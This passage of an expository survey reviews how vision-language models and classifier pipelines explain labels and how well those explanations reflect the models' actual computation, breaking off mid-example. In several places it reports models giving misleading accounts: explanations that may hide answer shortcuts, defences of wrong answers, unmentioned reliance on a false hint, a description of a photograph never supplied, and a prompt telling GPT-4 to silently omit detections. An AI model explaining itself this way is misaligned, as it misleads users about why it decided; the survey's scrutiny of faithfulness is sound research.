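Park and colleagues' ACT-X dataset covers 18,030 images of 397 activities, with three explanations each. Workers saw the correct activity and completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because..". Their VQA-X dataset has 41,817 explanations of answers to questions about photographs, such as "Is this a healthy meal?" Park and colleagues favoured questions that people had judged too hard for a child under nine, because easy questions, such as the colour of a banana, leave little to explain. They also included pairs of similar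 photographs that give the same question different answers, so that a stock reason would fit only one. For some of the test images, workers outlined the regions that best justified the answer.

The model first chooses an answer or activity from a fixed list. A second part combines this choice with the image and question to produce an attention map, a 14 by 14 grid of weights that add up to one. The model uses these weights to average the image features, and an LSTM generates the explanation from the result. The model never trains on the outlined regions. It learns where to point only by learning which places help it reproduce people's explanations and answers.

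| Measure | VQA-X | ACT-X |
|---|---|---|
| Text at least as good as a person's, without pointing | 40.1% | 21.4% |
| Text at least as good as a person's, with pointing | 45.1% | 38.2% |
| Match to outlined regions, answering part's map | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Match to outlined regions, explanation part's map | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The first two rows come from human judges, who compared generated explanations with human ones for cases that the model had answered correctly. The last two are rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Park and colleagues conclude that pointing improves the text and that learning from text improves the pointing. The kind of text also matters. On ACT-X, the same model reached only 22.9% when trained on plain descriptions.

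Pointing clearly improves the text, but by less in realistic use. The ACT-X explanations in the table were generated with the correct activity as input, and pointing raised their CIDEr score from 33.3 to 58.7. When the model explained its own predictions, pointing raised the score from 16.9 to 22.0.

The model has two attention maps. The answering part uses one to choose the answer, and the explanation part produces the other after the answer is known. On ACT-X, the first map had almost no correlation with the regions people chose, while the second matched them fairly well. Training on people's reasons taught the model to point to the regions people would choose, which may differ from the regions it used to choose the answer.

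Park and colleagues also asked people to guess whether the model had answered correctly. Participants saw the image, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the model's answer. On ACT-X, they guessed correctly 51.5% of the time without an explanation, 76.5% with text from the version that did not point, and 80.5% with text and pointing. The explanations helped, but an explanation can reveal the model's answer. If it describes vacuuming and the correct activity is something else, the reader knows the model was wrong without learning why.

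### Vision-language models that write boxes

Recent vision-language models can write a box into their text as four numbers, the coordinates of two opposite corners. *GRIT* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models to do this using only 20 questions with images and answers. Training rewarded a correct final answer, the right layout, and at least one group of four numbers in the form of a box. Counting questions had an optional bonus for the right number of boxes. No reward depended on where the boxes were.

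The boxes were still better placed after training. Fan and colleagues measured intersection over union, the area shared by the generated and annotated regions divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size that overlap by half score 0.33. On questions about spatial relations, one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, averaged 0.12 when prompted to reason with boxes before training and 0.33 afterward. Its accuracy on these questions was 73% after training, compared with 50% when the untrained model answered directly.

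A box in the text can still have little to do with the words around it. In one of the paper's examples, the model writes that there are six zebras in an image of seven, then lists seven boxes. Fan and colleagues found that deleting the boxes from the first half of the reasoning reduced the model's attention to the image in the second half, but they did not report whether the answers changed.

*Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) judges whether an image supports or contradicts a claim and writes a justification. A language model then extracts a phrase from the justification, and a detector draws a box around what the phrase describes. The detector's result doesn't change the label. *iVGR* (2026) aims to transfer the skill of locating evidence to text-only reasoning. That might preserve accuracy, but it would leave the reader with no boxes to check.

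### A visible feature may not be the one that mattered

A box around a grebe's red eye lets a reader confirm that the eye is there, but the classifier may still have relied on the water around the bird. Training a classifier to find the right evidence does not ensure that it uses that evidence. In *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers both to distinguish real photographs from AI-generated ones and to mark visible flaws, such as warped edges. The classifiers learned to find some of the flaws but still based their decisions largely on other features that people could not interpret.

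In *VIGOR*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) distinguish linking words to regions after a prediction from identifying the evidence the model used. They derived maps from inside 26 vision-language models and compared them with the regions annotated for each concept. No model's maps pointed to the right region more than 38.7% of the time, compared with 5.7% for random maps. The models may often have relied on the wrong places, or the maps may not accurately show what they relied on.

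A more direct test is to remove the evidence. In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained small models to answer questions about videos and give reasons that cite boxes in the frames. They then blacked out the cited boxes and counted how many correct answers became wrong. As a control, they blacked out boxes of the same size elsewhere in the same frames.

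Hiding the cited boxes made 9.7% of correct answers wrong on simulated videos of colliding objects, compared with 4.5% for the control. On real videos the figures were 2.3% and 2.1%, so the answers hardly depended on the boxes. Yet in both cases the boxes had passed the usual check of whether they surround the named object.

In the real videos, the models could make up for the missing evidence with other frames, because a citation covered about two of the sixteen frames and the named object was usually visible in fourteen. When Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy hid the object in every frame where a detector found it, 10.2% of correct answers became wrong, compared with 5.5% for the control. The answers therefore depended on the objects, but hardly at all on the particular boxes the models cited as evidence.

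## How do vision-language models explain the labels they give?

The 2016 bird system and the pointing model of Park and colleagues use one part to choose the label and another to write the explanation. Since 2022, researchers have also built single models that do both, and anyone can now ask a general chatbot for a label and a reason in the same message. In a single network, the explanation can in principle draw on whatever produced the label, but it may not, and the usual training does little to encourage it.

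### One text instead of two programs

Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022), in *NLX-GPT*, objected that a separate explainer has no connection to the reasoning behind the answer. Their model's image encoder comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, and it stays fixed during training. A small GPT-2 language model receives the image features and a question, then continues the text. Asked "Is it raining?" about one photograph, it wrote "yes because the ground is wet and people are using umbrellas".

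In this design, the label is the first word or two of the generated text, not a class picked from a fixed list with a logit for each. The language model was trained first on image captions, then on answers and reasons that people had written, including Park and colleagues' two datasets. The loss is the same kind as the bird generator's relevance loss, summed over the words of both the answer and the reason.

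The explanations were much better than earlier ones. On the activity photographs, a judge found 89% of them at least as good as a person's, compared with 38% for Park and colleagues' model. Some of that gain comes from better components rather than from merging the two jobs. When Sammani and colleagues replaced the CLIP encoder with an older one, the CIDEr score on questions about photographs fell from 108.5 to 81.6. The model's answers to those questions were 83.1% accurate, against 80.5% for the best earlier system, but its accuracy in judging whether a picture supports a statement was lower, at 73.9% against 79.5%.

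The answer and the reason can contradict each other even within one text. For another photograph, the model answered the question about rain with "no because the ground is wet and the sky is grey". Sammani and colleagues suspected that the training loss caused this, because it gives the answer no more weight than any other word. They tried giving answer words more weight, but it didn't help.

They claim that the design makes explanations faithful, but they did not test this. One reason to doubt the claim is that a user can type in an answer from another system and the model will write a reason for it, even though the model had no part in producing that answer.

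### Explanations written without the picture

In *Uni-NLX*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2023) trained one vision-language model on seven tasks at once, with about a million examples. Each example is a question followed by "the answer is X because Y". For image classification, the question is always "What category is this?" The combined model did about as well as seven separate ones.

People had written reasons for only some of these tasks, so Sammani and Deligiannis used ChatGPT to write more. For a dataset called ImageNetX, they gave it the names of 1,000 classes, but no photographs, and asked for the physical features of each class. They collected 50 descriptions per class and attached each one to three training photographs. These texts are what the 2016 bird paper calls definitions, and the trained model learned to write definitions too. It explained the label "bald eagle" by the bird's white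 head and yellow beak, which a photograph can show, but also by its weight of up to 14 pounds and its keen eyesight.

For the other new dataset, ChatGPT turned written descriptions of photographs into questions, answers and explanations. At first the prompt asked for "an explanation", and ChatGPT mostly produced phrases such as "the text describes that...". These were accurate, since ChatGPT was working from text, but useless for training a model to talk about pictures. So Sammani and Deligiannis changed the prompt to ask for "more information about the answer".

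A footnote in the paper correctly describes its "explanations" as supplementary information about the outcome, not an account of the decision process. The paper later presents features such as a red breast as concepts "which influenced the prediction", but nothing in the training or the tests supports that.

### Answer first or reasons first

*The Illusion of Competence* (2024) describes NLX-GPT and Uni-NLX as generating answers and explanations simultaneously, in contrast to Park and colleagues' two steps. Strictly speaking, the model writes from left to right, so the answer comes first. If $I$ is the image, $q$ the question, $a$ the answer and $e$ the explanation, then

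$$p(a,e\mid I,q)=p(a\mid I,q)\;p(e\mid I,q,a)$$

When a model writes its label before its explanation, the explanation cannot influence the label. It could still accurately describe how the model reached the label, since a transformer can access its internal activations for earlier words. Those activations may contain traces of how it reached the label, but writing the explanation second does not make the model use them.

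The alternative is to write the reasoning $r$ first and then the answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought. The probability of an answer is then an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

$$p(a\mid I,q)=\sum_r p(r\mid I,q)\;p(a\mid I,q,r)$$

When a vision-language model writes its reasoning before its label, the reasoning can affect the label, but the label may still depend only on the image. Suppose a model labels a photograph "western grebe" with probability 0.90 after writing "the eye is red". If an experimenter changes the sentence to "the eye is dark" and the probability only drops to 0.88, the stated reason hardly mattered. If it drops to 0.20, the model did use the sentence. Neither result shows why the model wrote "red". It may have detected the eye colour in the photograph, or it may have identified the bird from its outline and added the eye colour it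 had learned for that species.

A vision-language model's explanation can influence its label only if the model writes the explanation first. In either order, the explanation may not reflect how the model chose the label. Experiments on language models have found answers that did not depend on the written reasoning, and stated reasons that were misleading.

### What a model learns by copying human reasons

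The main objection to supervised training is that the people who wrote the target explanations saw the photograph and the correct answer but knew nothing about the model. Suppose two models both answer "yellow" when asked about the colour of a banana. One uses the image, while the other has learned that the answer to this question is nearly always "yellow", a habit that Sammani and colleagues warn about. Both train on the same human sentence, perhaps "because the peel is yellow", and both get a lower loss the more closely they reproduce it, regardless of how they reached the answer. If anything, this trains the second model to give explanations that hide its habit.

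The problem is worse when the answer is wrong. The model learns from explanations that people gave for correct answers, so it will tend to defend a wrong answer as if it were right. Common scoring methods also miss this. Sammani and colleagues showed their human judges only explanations of correct answers, and one of their two sets of automatic scores also excludes wrong answers, on the assumption that an explanation of a wrong answer is itself wrong. That assumption is reasonable for measuring quality, but scores based on it leave out the cases in which a reader most needs a warning.

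Joint training may also change the answers, by teaching the shared network to detect the features people mention, but this would have to be shown for the model in question. An earlier system by Wu and Mooney offers a partial remedy. According to Sammani and colleagues, it discarded human explanations whose Grad-CAM heatmap did not match the heatmap for the predicted answer, so the choice of training sentences depended partly on the model's own computation.

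### Asking a general model to classify and explain

Current general models need no special training for this task, only a prompt. In May 2026, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, measured what happens when the prompt asks for increasingly formal explanations. Each prompt contained one or five labelled example pictures for each of two, three or four classes, and the model had to classify a new picture. The pictures came from four datasets: everyday objects, textures, flower species and pet breeds. The prompt told the model to use only visible evidence, and asked for one of five formats:

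1. **Label only.**
2. **Free text:** a short explanation of why the visible evidence supports the label.
3. **Features:** the shortest sufficient list of visible features.
4. **Rules:** the picture's features, an IF–THEN rule for each class, and a statement of which rule applies.
5. **Logic statements:** the same kind of evidence in description logic, a formal notation that a program can check.

In the four explaining formats, the explanation came before the label. These are the percentages of correct labels:

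| Format | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 VL 8B | LLaMA 4 Scout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 96.9 | 94.4 | 95.1 | 88.5 | 93.8 |
| Free text | 97.2 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Features | 96.9 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 93.1 |
| Rules | 95.8 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 86.5 | 92.3 |
| Logic statements | 96.2 | 92.4 | 83.0 | 88.9 | 90.1 |

The average falls at every step, hence the paper's title, but the title overstates the effect of ordinary sentences. Free text lowered the average by 0.2 points, or about two pictures in 1,152, and two of the four models did slightly better with it. Most of the drop at the bottom of the table comes from Qwen3 VL 8B, a small model that lost 12 points when it had to write logic. Without it, the average falls only from 93.3% to 92.5%. The paper also reports the steepest decline for textures, but its figures show the smallest decline there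 (3.2 points, against 4.1 for pets).

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues did not test having the model give the label before the explanation. Their results therefore cannot show whether performance fell because the model had to explain its label or because it had to write something difficult before answering.

A GPT-5 model then scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine measures:

| Measure | Free text | Features | Rules | Logic |
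|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions everything relevant in the picture | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.70 | 2.31 |
| Mentions nothing that is absent | 4.46 | 4.81 | 4.77 | 4.40 |
| Counts correctly | 4.68 | 4.68 | 4.37 | 4.20 |
| Easy to understand | 4.95 | 4.99 | 4.92 | 3.97 |
| Concise | 4.81 | 4.97 | 4.95 | 4.94 |
| Specific | 3.73 | 3.81 | 4.14 | 2.85 |
| Separates the class from the others | 3.69 | 3.62 | 3.91 | 3.10 |
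| Follows the instructions | 4.70 | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Logically coherent | 4.84 | 4.89 | 4.72 | 2.97 |

Explanations in the first three formats were easy to read and mostly free of invented features. They were weaker at naming what distinguishes one class from another, which is the purpose of explaining a label. Three researchers scored 192 of the cases, and their average scores correlated with the model's at above 0.60 on six of the nine measures. This is decent agreement, but the model's scores could still be wrong in individual cases.

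The scores for separating the classes were also the most consistent predictor of a correct label, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.35 outside the logic format. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues take this as a sign that a model that finds the distinguishing evidence can both use it and describe it. A simpler possible explanation is that the scoring model saw the picture and the predicted label, and good evidence is easier to find for a correct label. None of the nine measures tests whether the stated features affected the decision, so the study is informative about correctness and plausibility but not faithfulness.

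### Do written reasons help with look-alike classes?

The classes in that study were few and often easy to tell apart. In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) gave five models the harder task of naming the aircraft, flower, car or pet breed without a list to choose from. They compared prompts to answer directly with prompts to reason first. Reasoning lowered each model's average accuracy by 2 to 6 points. One model's accuracy on cars fell from 82.6% to 56.8%.

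Zhu and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as consistent across all four datasets, but all five models improved on the pet dataset, three of them by about 10 points. They attribute the overall loss to the length of the reasoning. When they trained a model with a reward for reasoning of a set length, accuracy fell as the required length rose from under 20 characters to between 60 and 80, which is still only about a dozen words. Training on reasoning written by GPT-4o, a stronger model, also worked less well than training on answers alone.

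He, Geng and Peng (2026), in *Fine-R1*, got the opposite result with more structured reasoning. Their model describes the picture, lists the species it could be, compares them and then decides. It first learned from 404 examples that a larger model had written with the correct name in hand. It then went through reinforcement learning, which included a reward for responding differently to a similar-looking class. For a piece of generated text $o$, the relevant ratio is

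$$g=\frac{\pi(o\mid q,x)}{\pi(o\mid q,x_{\text{neg}})}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives the text, $x$ is the photograph and $x_{\text{neg}}$ is a photograph of the most similar other class. If the model would write the same text equally readily for both photographs, $g$ is 1, and training pushes it higher. The 2016 bird reward had no such comparison between pictures.

The smaller version of Fine-R1 beat a model trained with reinforcement learning but without written reasoning by 10 points on classes not seen in training. Fine-R1 also had an extra reward, so the gain can't be attributed to written reasoning alone. The gain also doesn't show that the model's reasons are good. The researchers kept training examples that reached the right name, but the features cited in those examples could still be wrong or irrelevant to the answer.

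Outside species naming, *VisRes Bench* (2025) found that models consistently did better on visual puzzles when they reasoned before answering. Reasoning in words may help more when a task has several steps than when it depends on one small visual difference, though the gains on pets do not fully fit this explanation.

### Naming the species, and the features that separate it

An explanation of a bird's label needs the right species and the right features, and general models are still unreliable at both. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same bird photographs that Hendricks and colleagues used. InternVL3, an open model, could almost always tell a bird from an insect, and it chose the right genus 91% of the time. When the alternatives came from the same genus, such as a black-footed and a Laysan albatross,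 it answered 62% of yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. *RealBirdID* (2026) reports a similar gap for an off-the-shelf model, which got 76% of genera right but only 41% of species, although choosing among 3,561 species is much harder than answering a yes-or-no question.

Yu and colleagues also asked about the features themselves:

| Feature | InternVL3 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
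|---|---|---|
| Colours, average | 47% | 61% |
| Eye colour | 85% | 50% |
| Patterns, average | 50% | 65% |
| Shapes, average | 31% | 47% |
| Bill length | 71% | 86% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash is the stronger model on most of these, but it got the eye colour right only half the time. Some of the errors may be in the dataset's feature labels, since non-experts supplied them and people disagree about where brown ends and grey begins. The figures date from June 2026, and newer models may do better. Even so, a fluent sentence about a red eye and a pointed bill is worth checking against the photograph.

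The network may also distinguish things that its text gets wrong. Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the image features that LLaVA, another open model, produced for aerial images of aircraft. The classifier named 95% of the aircraft correctly, while LLaVA's own multiple-choice answers were right 60% of the time. The classifier had the advantage of labelled training examples, but its accuracy shows that the features contained information LLaVA's answers didn't fully use.

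Text in the prompt can override the image. When Yu and colleagues added a false hint, such as "the bird in the image seems to be a black-footed albatross", Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 71% to 29%, far below chance. They did not ask the model to explain its answers. A faithful explanation would have had to mention the hint, but a model trained on descriptions of birds has learned to describe plumage.

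*MIRAGE* (2026) gives an example in which Gemini 3 Pro was asked to identify the bird in a photograph, but no photograph was attached. The model named a red-shouldered hawk and described the rusty-red bars on its chest and the reddish-brown patch on its shoulder. These are the right features for the species, so a reader who checked them against a field guide would find nothing wrong.

*DeepTaxon* (2026) proposes relying less on what a model learned in training about tens of thousands of species. The system retrieves labelled reference photographs and reasons by comparing the image with them. A reader can check the comparison against the same photographs, but cannot check whether it decided the label.

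## Can an explanation be drawn from the classifier's own computation?

The 2016 bird generator would produce the same sentence even if the classifier had reached its label in a different way. Some newer methods try to avoid this by measuring what raised the score for the chosen label, or at least what the feature vector contains, and then looking for words that describe it. The measurement can be precise because a program can read every number in the network. Finding the words is harder because a classifier trained on pictures and labels has no vocabulary beyond its class names. All of these methods therefore use another model's vocabulary, which may not accurately describe what was measured.

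### Naming the most influential neurons

The pipeline of Wojciechowski and colleagues works on convolutional classifiers. It first looks for the neurons (here, convolutional filters) that mattered most for the label, using a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. This starts from the score of the predicted class and passes it backward through the network. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

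$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Here $R_i$ is the relevance of neuron $i$, $j$ runs over the neurons in the next layer, and $z_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ times the weight connecting it to neuron $j$. For example, if a neuron with a relevance of 3 received contributions of 4 and 2 from two neurons below it, those neurons get relevances of 2 and 1. The pipeline keeps the ten neurons with the highest relevance.

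An existing program called MILAN then collects the training images that activate each neuron most and names the neuron with a short phrase for the pattern they share, such as "gushes of water". To show where the neuron responded, the pipeline divides its activation map into a 3 × 3 grid and lists the cells where the activation exceeds half its maximum, with labels such as "top-left corner".

This produces a record of the class, the ten phrases and their positions. GPT-4 then turns the record into a paragraph. For one lakeside photograph, the paragraph mentions water in the lower half of the image, volcanoes and mountains in the upper half, and walkways at the bottom left.

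GPT-4 edits the record as it turns it into prose. The prompt tells it to leave out detected objects that do not fit the class, such as animal heads for the class "dentist", and never to mention the omission. This makes the text easier to read but may remove the most useful information. If a neuron for animal heads did push a photograph toward "dentist", someone looking for faults in the classifier would want to know. GPT-4 can also make an odd detection seem to fit the class. One explanation of the label "volcano" mentions "a gusher of water, which could be interpreted as lava". The water may well come from a neuron's description, but GPT-4 almost certainly added the remark about lava.

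Wojciechowski and colleagues asked people to compare the records with the finished texts, without showing them the photographs. The raters found information that was not in the record in 8% of the texts and important omissions in 44%. Many of the omissions are intentional, since the prompt asks for a summary. The raters considered 58% of the texts acceptable overall. When Llama 3 70B, an open model, replaced GPT-4, the share of texts with invented information rose to 46%.

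These figures measure only how accurately the prose reflects the record. If MILAN gives a neuron the wrong name, a text that repeats the name still counts as accurate. The paper acknowledges that both MILAN and relevance propagation occasionally produce incorrect results but doesn't measure how often.

### Switching off the neurons that the text names

To test faithfulness, Wojciechowski and colleagues had people read an explanation and choose up to five neurons from a list of MILAN's descriptions. The researchers then switched those neurons off and ran the classifier again. In a second test, people used white rectangles to cover the parts of the image that the explanation gave as reasons, up to half of the picture. In a third, they left only the parts mentioned in the explanation visible. The researchers compared their system with NLX-GPT, which writes its answer and reason as one text,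 and with an older image captioner.

| Share of labels that changed | Neuron pipeline | NLX-GPT | Captioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| After switching off the chosen neurons | 66% | 19% | 20% |
| After covering the stated reasons | 88% | 60% | 50% |
| After covering everything else | 66% | 84% | 80% |

A faithful explanation should score high in the first two rows and low in the third, and the pipeline does best in all three. The first result is good evidence that relevance propagation finds neurons that matter, and that a reader can still identify the neurons' names in GPT-4's output.

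However, the comparison favors the pipeline, because its texts are built from MILAN's phrases and people chose from a list of those phrases. For example, the explanations for a cradle and a wall clock both include a phrase about an "indent in an hourglass shape", which a reader can look for in the list. Someone given a caption that describes a bookshelf filled with books has to guess which neurons are relevant.

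The masking test also can't detect a wrong name. Suppose a neuron called "water" responds to anything blue. The text mentions water, the reader picks the neuron called "water", and masking that neuron changes the classifier's label. The explanation passes the test even though it is wrong about what the classifier uses.

The covering test involves the photograph, so it is a better check on the names and positions. But the pipeline's explanations are longer and list several regions, which may have led people to cover more of the picture. Even when everything except the stated regions was covered, two thirds of the labels changed. The texts therefore leave out a lot of what the classifier needs, unless the white rectangles caused the changes.

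All of these tests used a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, which classified only 41.4% of the validation images correctly. Wojciechowski and colleagues say that high accuracy was not their goal, which is reasonable for a first demonstration. But a weak classifier's predictions may change more easily than a strong one's, so the percentages may not hold for more accurate classifiers.

Ten people, half of them researchers who had published on explainable AI, also rated the explanations from 1 to 5. They gave the pipeline 3.07 for being convincing, compared with 2.25 for NLX-GPT and 2.08 for the captioner, though they found the captions easier to understand. These ratings measure plausibility, and none is high.

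### Borrowing CLIP's vocabulary

Neurons are awkward units for an explanation, because each needs its own description. Another approach is to translate the whole feature vector. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, did this with CLIP, which represents both pictures and text as vectors in one shared space. They gave the same photographs to a classifier and to CLIP, and fitted a linear map from the classifier's feature vector $z$ to CLIP's vector for the picture:

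$$h(z)=Wz+b$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimize the squared distance between the two vectors. It needs no captions or labels and leaves the classifier unchanged. A program can then compare $h(z)$ with CLIP's vector for any phrase by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The most similar phrases serve as the description.

Surprisingly, even such a simple map works. Networks trained on ImageNet without labels could sort pictures into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy once their features were in CLIP's space. The map still missed a good deal of the variation in the target features, although it accounted for more than 60% of it in many of the pairs of networks that Moayeri and colleagues tried. When they tested 28 attributes of objects and animals, parts were the most reliable and colours the least, so a reason such as "it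 has a red eye" may be unreliable. CLIP's text encoder also often ignores negation, so it would handle a reason such as "it does not have a black face" poorly.

A larger problem is that similarity measures what the picture contains, whether or not the classifier used it. A photograph of a cat on a sofa may have a feature vector close to "cushions" even if the cushions had no effect on the label "cat".

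Moayeri and colleagues also got around this by building a new classifier whose only inputs are the similarities to named concepts. The label then depends on the concepts by design, and a program can compute exactly how much each one added to a logit. Their classifier for ten classes used the 28 attributes and reached 93.8% accuracy. In one error, it mistook a truck for a ship, and the concept that most favoured "ship" over "truck" was "blue", probably because of the sky. This explanation describes the new classifier's arithmetic faithfully, but it is only as good as the similarity score for "blue" and does not explain the original network.

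### A classifier as a weighted list of words

With a shared space, one can also try to describe a classifier as a whole instead of one decision at a time. Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023), in *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*, trained simple classifiers on CLIP's image vectors to separate malignant from benign lesions. Such a classifier consists of one weight vector $w$. They then looked for the mixture of word vectors that came closest to it:

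$$w\approx\sum_k a_k\,t_k$$

Here $t_k$ is CLIP's vector for a word and $a_k$ is the word's weight. The words were 14 general adjectives, including "round", "coarse" and "asymmetric". For breast masses, "asymmetric" and "large" pointed most strongly to malignant, while "round" and "symmetric" pointed to benign, which agrees with what radiologists look for. For moles and melanomas, "coarse" pointed to malignant and "smooth" to benign, which also makes sense, but "asymmetric" leaned towards benign, the opposite of what dermatologists teach.

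The fit is very poor, however. The cosine similarity between the real weight vector and the one rebuilt from words was 0.11 for the breast task and 0.10 for the skin task. Squared, these figures mean that the words account for only about 1% of the vector's squared length. Fourteen random directions would cover 2 to 3% on average, since CLIP's vectors have 512 or 768 numbers, depending on the version. So one can learn almost nothing from the word list about how these classifiers work, even where it matches the textbooks.

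The words may still be useful. Twelve people without medical training judged 50 skin images twice, first unaided and then with the top three words for each label. Their accuracy rose from 52.2%, about what guessing would give, to 62.0%. The study was a small pilot without a comparison group, so practice from seeing the same images twice may explain some of the gain. The words that help a person sort moles are also not necessarily the ones the classifier depends on.

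### Writing sentences that match the features

In *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2025) aimed to explain any image classifier in full sentences, without training on human explanations. Their earlier models had learned from such explanations, and they now criticised those models as reflecting what annotators want to read.

The method starts from the classifier's last layer, which holds one weight vector for each of 1,000 named classes. It trains a small network to predict each class's vector from text such as "an image of a tench". Training takes about ten seconds. The network can then turn any text into a vector to compare with a photograph's features. Unlike Text-To-Concept, the method maps text into the classifier's own space.

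To write an explanation, GPT-2 generates several possible next words. The program compares each resulting partial sentence with the photograph's features and steers GPT-2 toward the closest ones. It repeats the whole process to produce several sentences, then uses CLIP, which had no part in the classification, to pick the one that best matches the photograph.

A dictionary of 1,000 class names is very small for translating whole sentences. Sammani and Deligiannis tested how well the translation generalizes by training on 900 classes and predicting the weight vectors of the other 100. With the predicted vectors, a ResNet-50 correctly labeled 33% of photographs of the new classes when choosing from all 1,000 classes, and 51% when choosing only from the new ones. The figures for a large vision transformer were 2% and 47%. The predicted vectors are therefore roughly right, but far from exact.

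The sentences also mix sense and nonsense. When a classifier misclassified a leatherback turtle as a volcano, the explanation mentioned "a bright red glow", which may be a real clue to the mistake, but it also mentioned fire and flowing lava. The explanation for a photograph of a pill bottle was about caffeine and garlic powder. For one transformer, the top concept for a tench, a fish, was "10 legs". Sammani and Deligiannis suggest that the fins appear in separate patches, which the network misidentifies as legs, but a faulty translation into words would explain the result just as well.

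Sammani and Deligiannis tested 38 classifiers and report that their method's sentences often beat those of supervised models. The clearest gain is on CLIP-Score, which uses CLIP to measure how well a text fits a picture (30.6 against 28.5 for a ResNet-50). But CLIP had already chosen the sentence being scored, and the score does not involve the classifier. Only one of their measures does. An image generator makes a picture from the sentence, and the program compares the classifier's features for that picture with its features for the original. On this measure, their method scored 0.708 for a ResNet-50, while the supervised models scored between 0.703 and 0.710. It did worse on DINOv2-B, a transformer, with 0.314 against at least 0.354. Sammani and Deligiannis consider the measure suboptimal, and a generated picture is a rough stand-in for a sentence. Still, these results don't show that their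 sentences are more faithful to the classifier.

### Isolating the features behind the label

Both translation methods begin with the full feature vector, which can encode the background as well as the object being classified. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) introduces TEXTER, a system meant to remove the irrelevant features first. TEXTER scores each neuron by how much the class logit rises as the features grow from zero to their actual values, and keeps the top six. It then generates a "concept image" that activates these six neurons as strongly as possible, maps the image's features into CLIP's space, and finds the closest phrases. For one photograph of a cat and cushions, Text-To-Concept returned "cushions" and TEXTER returned "whisker spots".

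The concept images contain much of what the classifier responds to. A ResNet-50 gave them the original label 92% of the time. A vision transformer did so only 11% of the time at first, but 99% after the program rewrote its features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns them into a much longer list of mostly zeros. However, an artificial picture could get the same label for somewhat different reasons.

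The main scores for TEXTER's phrases are less informative, because they measure how well the phrases fit TEXTER's own concept images. Text-To-Concept scores better than TEXTER when phrases are compared with the original photographs. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that neither kind of score directly measures what caused the decision.

In one test, a segmentation program finds the region that fits each phrase and gradually deletes it from the photograph. If the phrase names something the classifier depends on, the class score should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the score curve is better. On a ResNet-50, the area was 0.28 for TEXTER, 0.31 for Text-To-Concept and 0.30 for random phrases about the class. TEXTER did best on all five networks, but on the ResNet-50 its margin was small and Text-To-Concept did no better than the random phrases.

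### How far does a phrase move the score?

The same team then stopped using artificial pictures. Their method FaithTrace, introduced in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026), ranks phrases by directly calculating how each would affect the class logit. It shifts the feature vector slightly to fit a phrase better and checks whether the logit goes up.

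The first task is to find the direction of the nudge. FaithTrace uses the linear map from Text-To-Concept, so the similarity between the photograph and a phrase $t$ is

$$s=\frac{\hat t\cdot h}{\lVert h\rVert},\qquad h=Wz+b$$

where $\hat t$ is CLIP's vector for the phrase, scaled to length 1. The direction that raises $s$ fastest is its derivative with respect to $z$. The quotient rule gives the derivative with respect to $h$, and the chain rule adds the factor $W^\top$:

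$$v_t=\frac{\partial s}{\partial z}=W^\top\,\frac{\hat t-s\,\hat h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

Here $\hat h$ is $h$ scaled to length 1. FaithTrace also scales $v_t$ to length 1, which gives $\hat v_t$, so that only its direction matters. For a small step $\epsilon$ in that direction, the class logit $S_c$ changes by

$$S_c(z+\epsilon\hat v_t)-S_c(z)\;\approx\;\epsilon\,\nabla S_c(z)\cdot\hat v_t$$

The last product, the directional derivative of the logit, is the phrase's influence score. In a network whose last layer adds up weighted features, $\nabla S_c$ is the weight vector of the class.

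In an invented example with two features, the first responds to red eyes and the second to rippled water, and a photograph of a western grebe has the features $z=(3,4)$. The grebe logit is $2z_1+z_2=10$. Suppose for simplicity that the classifier's space and CLIP's are identical, so $h=z$, with "red eye" at $(1,0)$ and "rippled water" at $(0,1)$. Dividing $h$ by its length, 5, gives $\hat h=(0.6,\,0.8)$.

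For "red eye", the similarity is 0.6. Subtracting $0.6\times(0.6,\,0.8)$ from $(1,0)$ leaves $(0.64,\,-0.48)$, which becomes $(0.8,\,-0.6)$ when scaled to length 1. The same steps for "rippled water" give the opposite direction.

| Phrase | Similarity | Direction | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red eye" | 0.6 | (0.8, −0.6) | 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = +1.0 |
| "rippled water" | 0.8 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = −1.0 |

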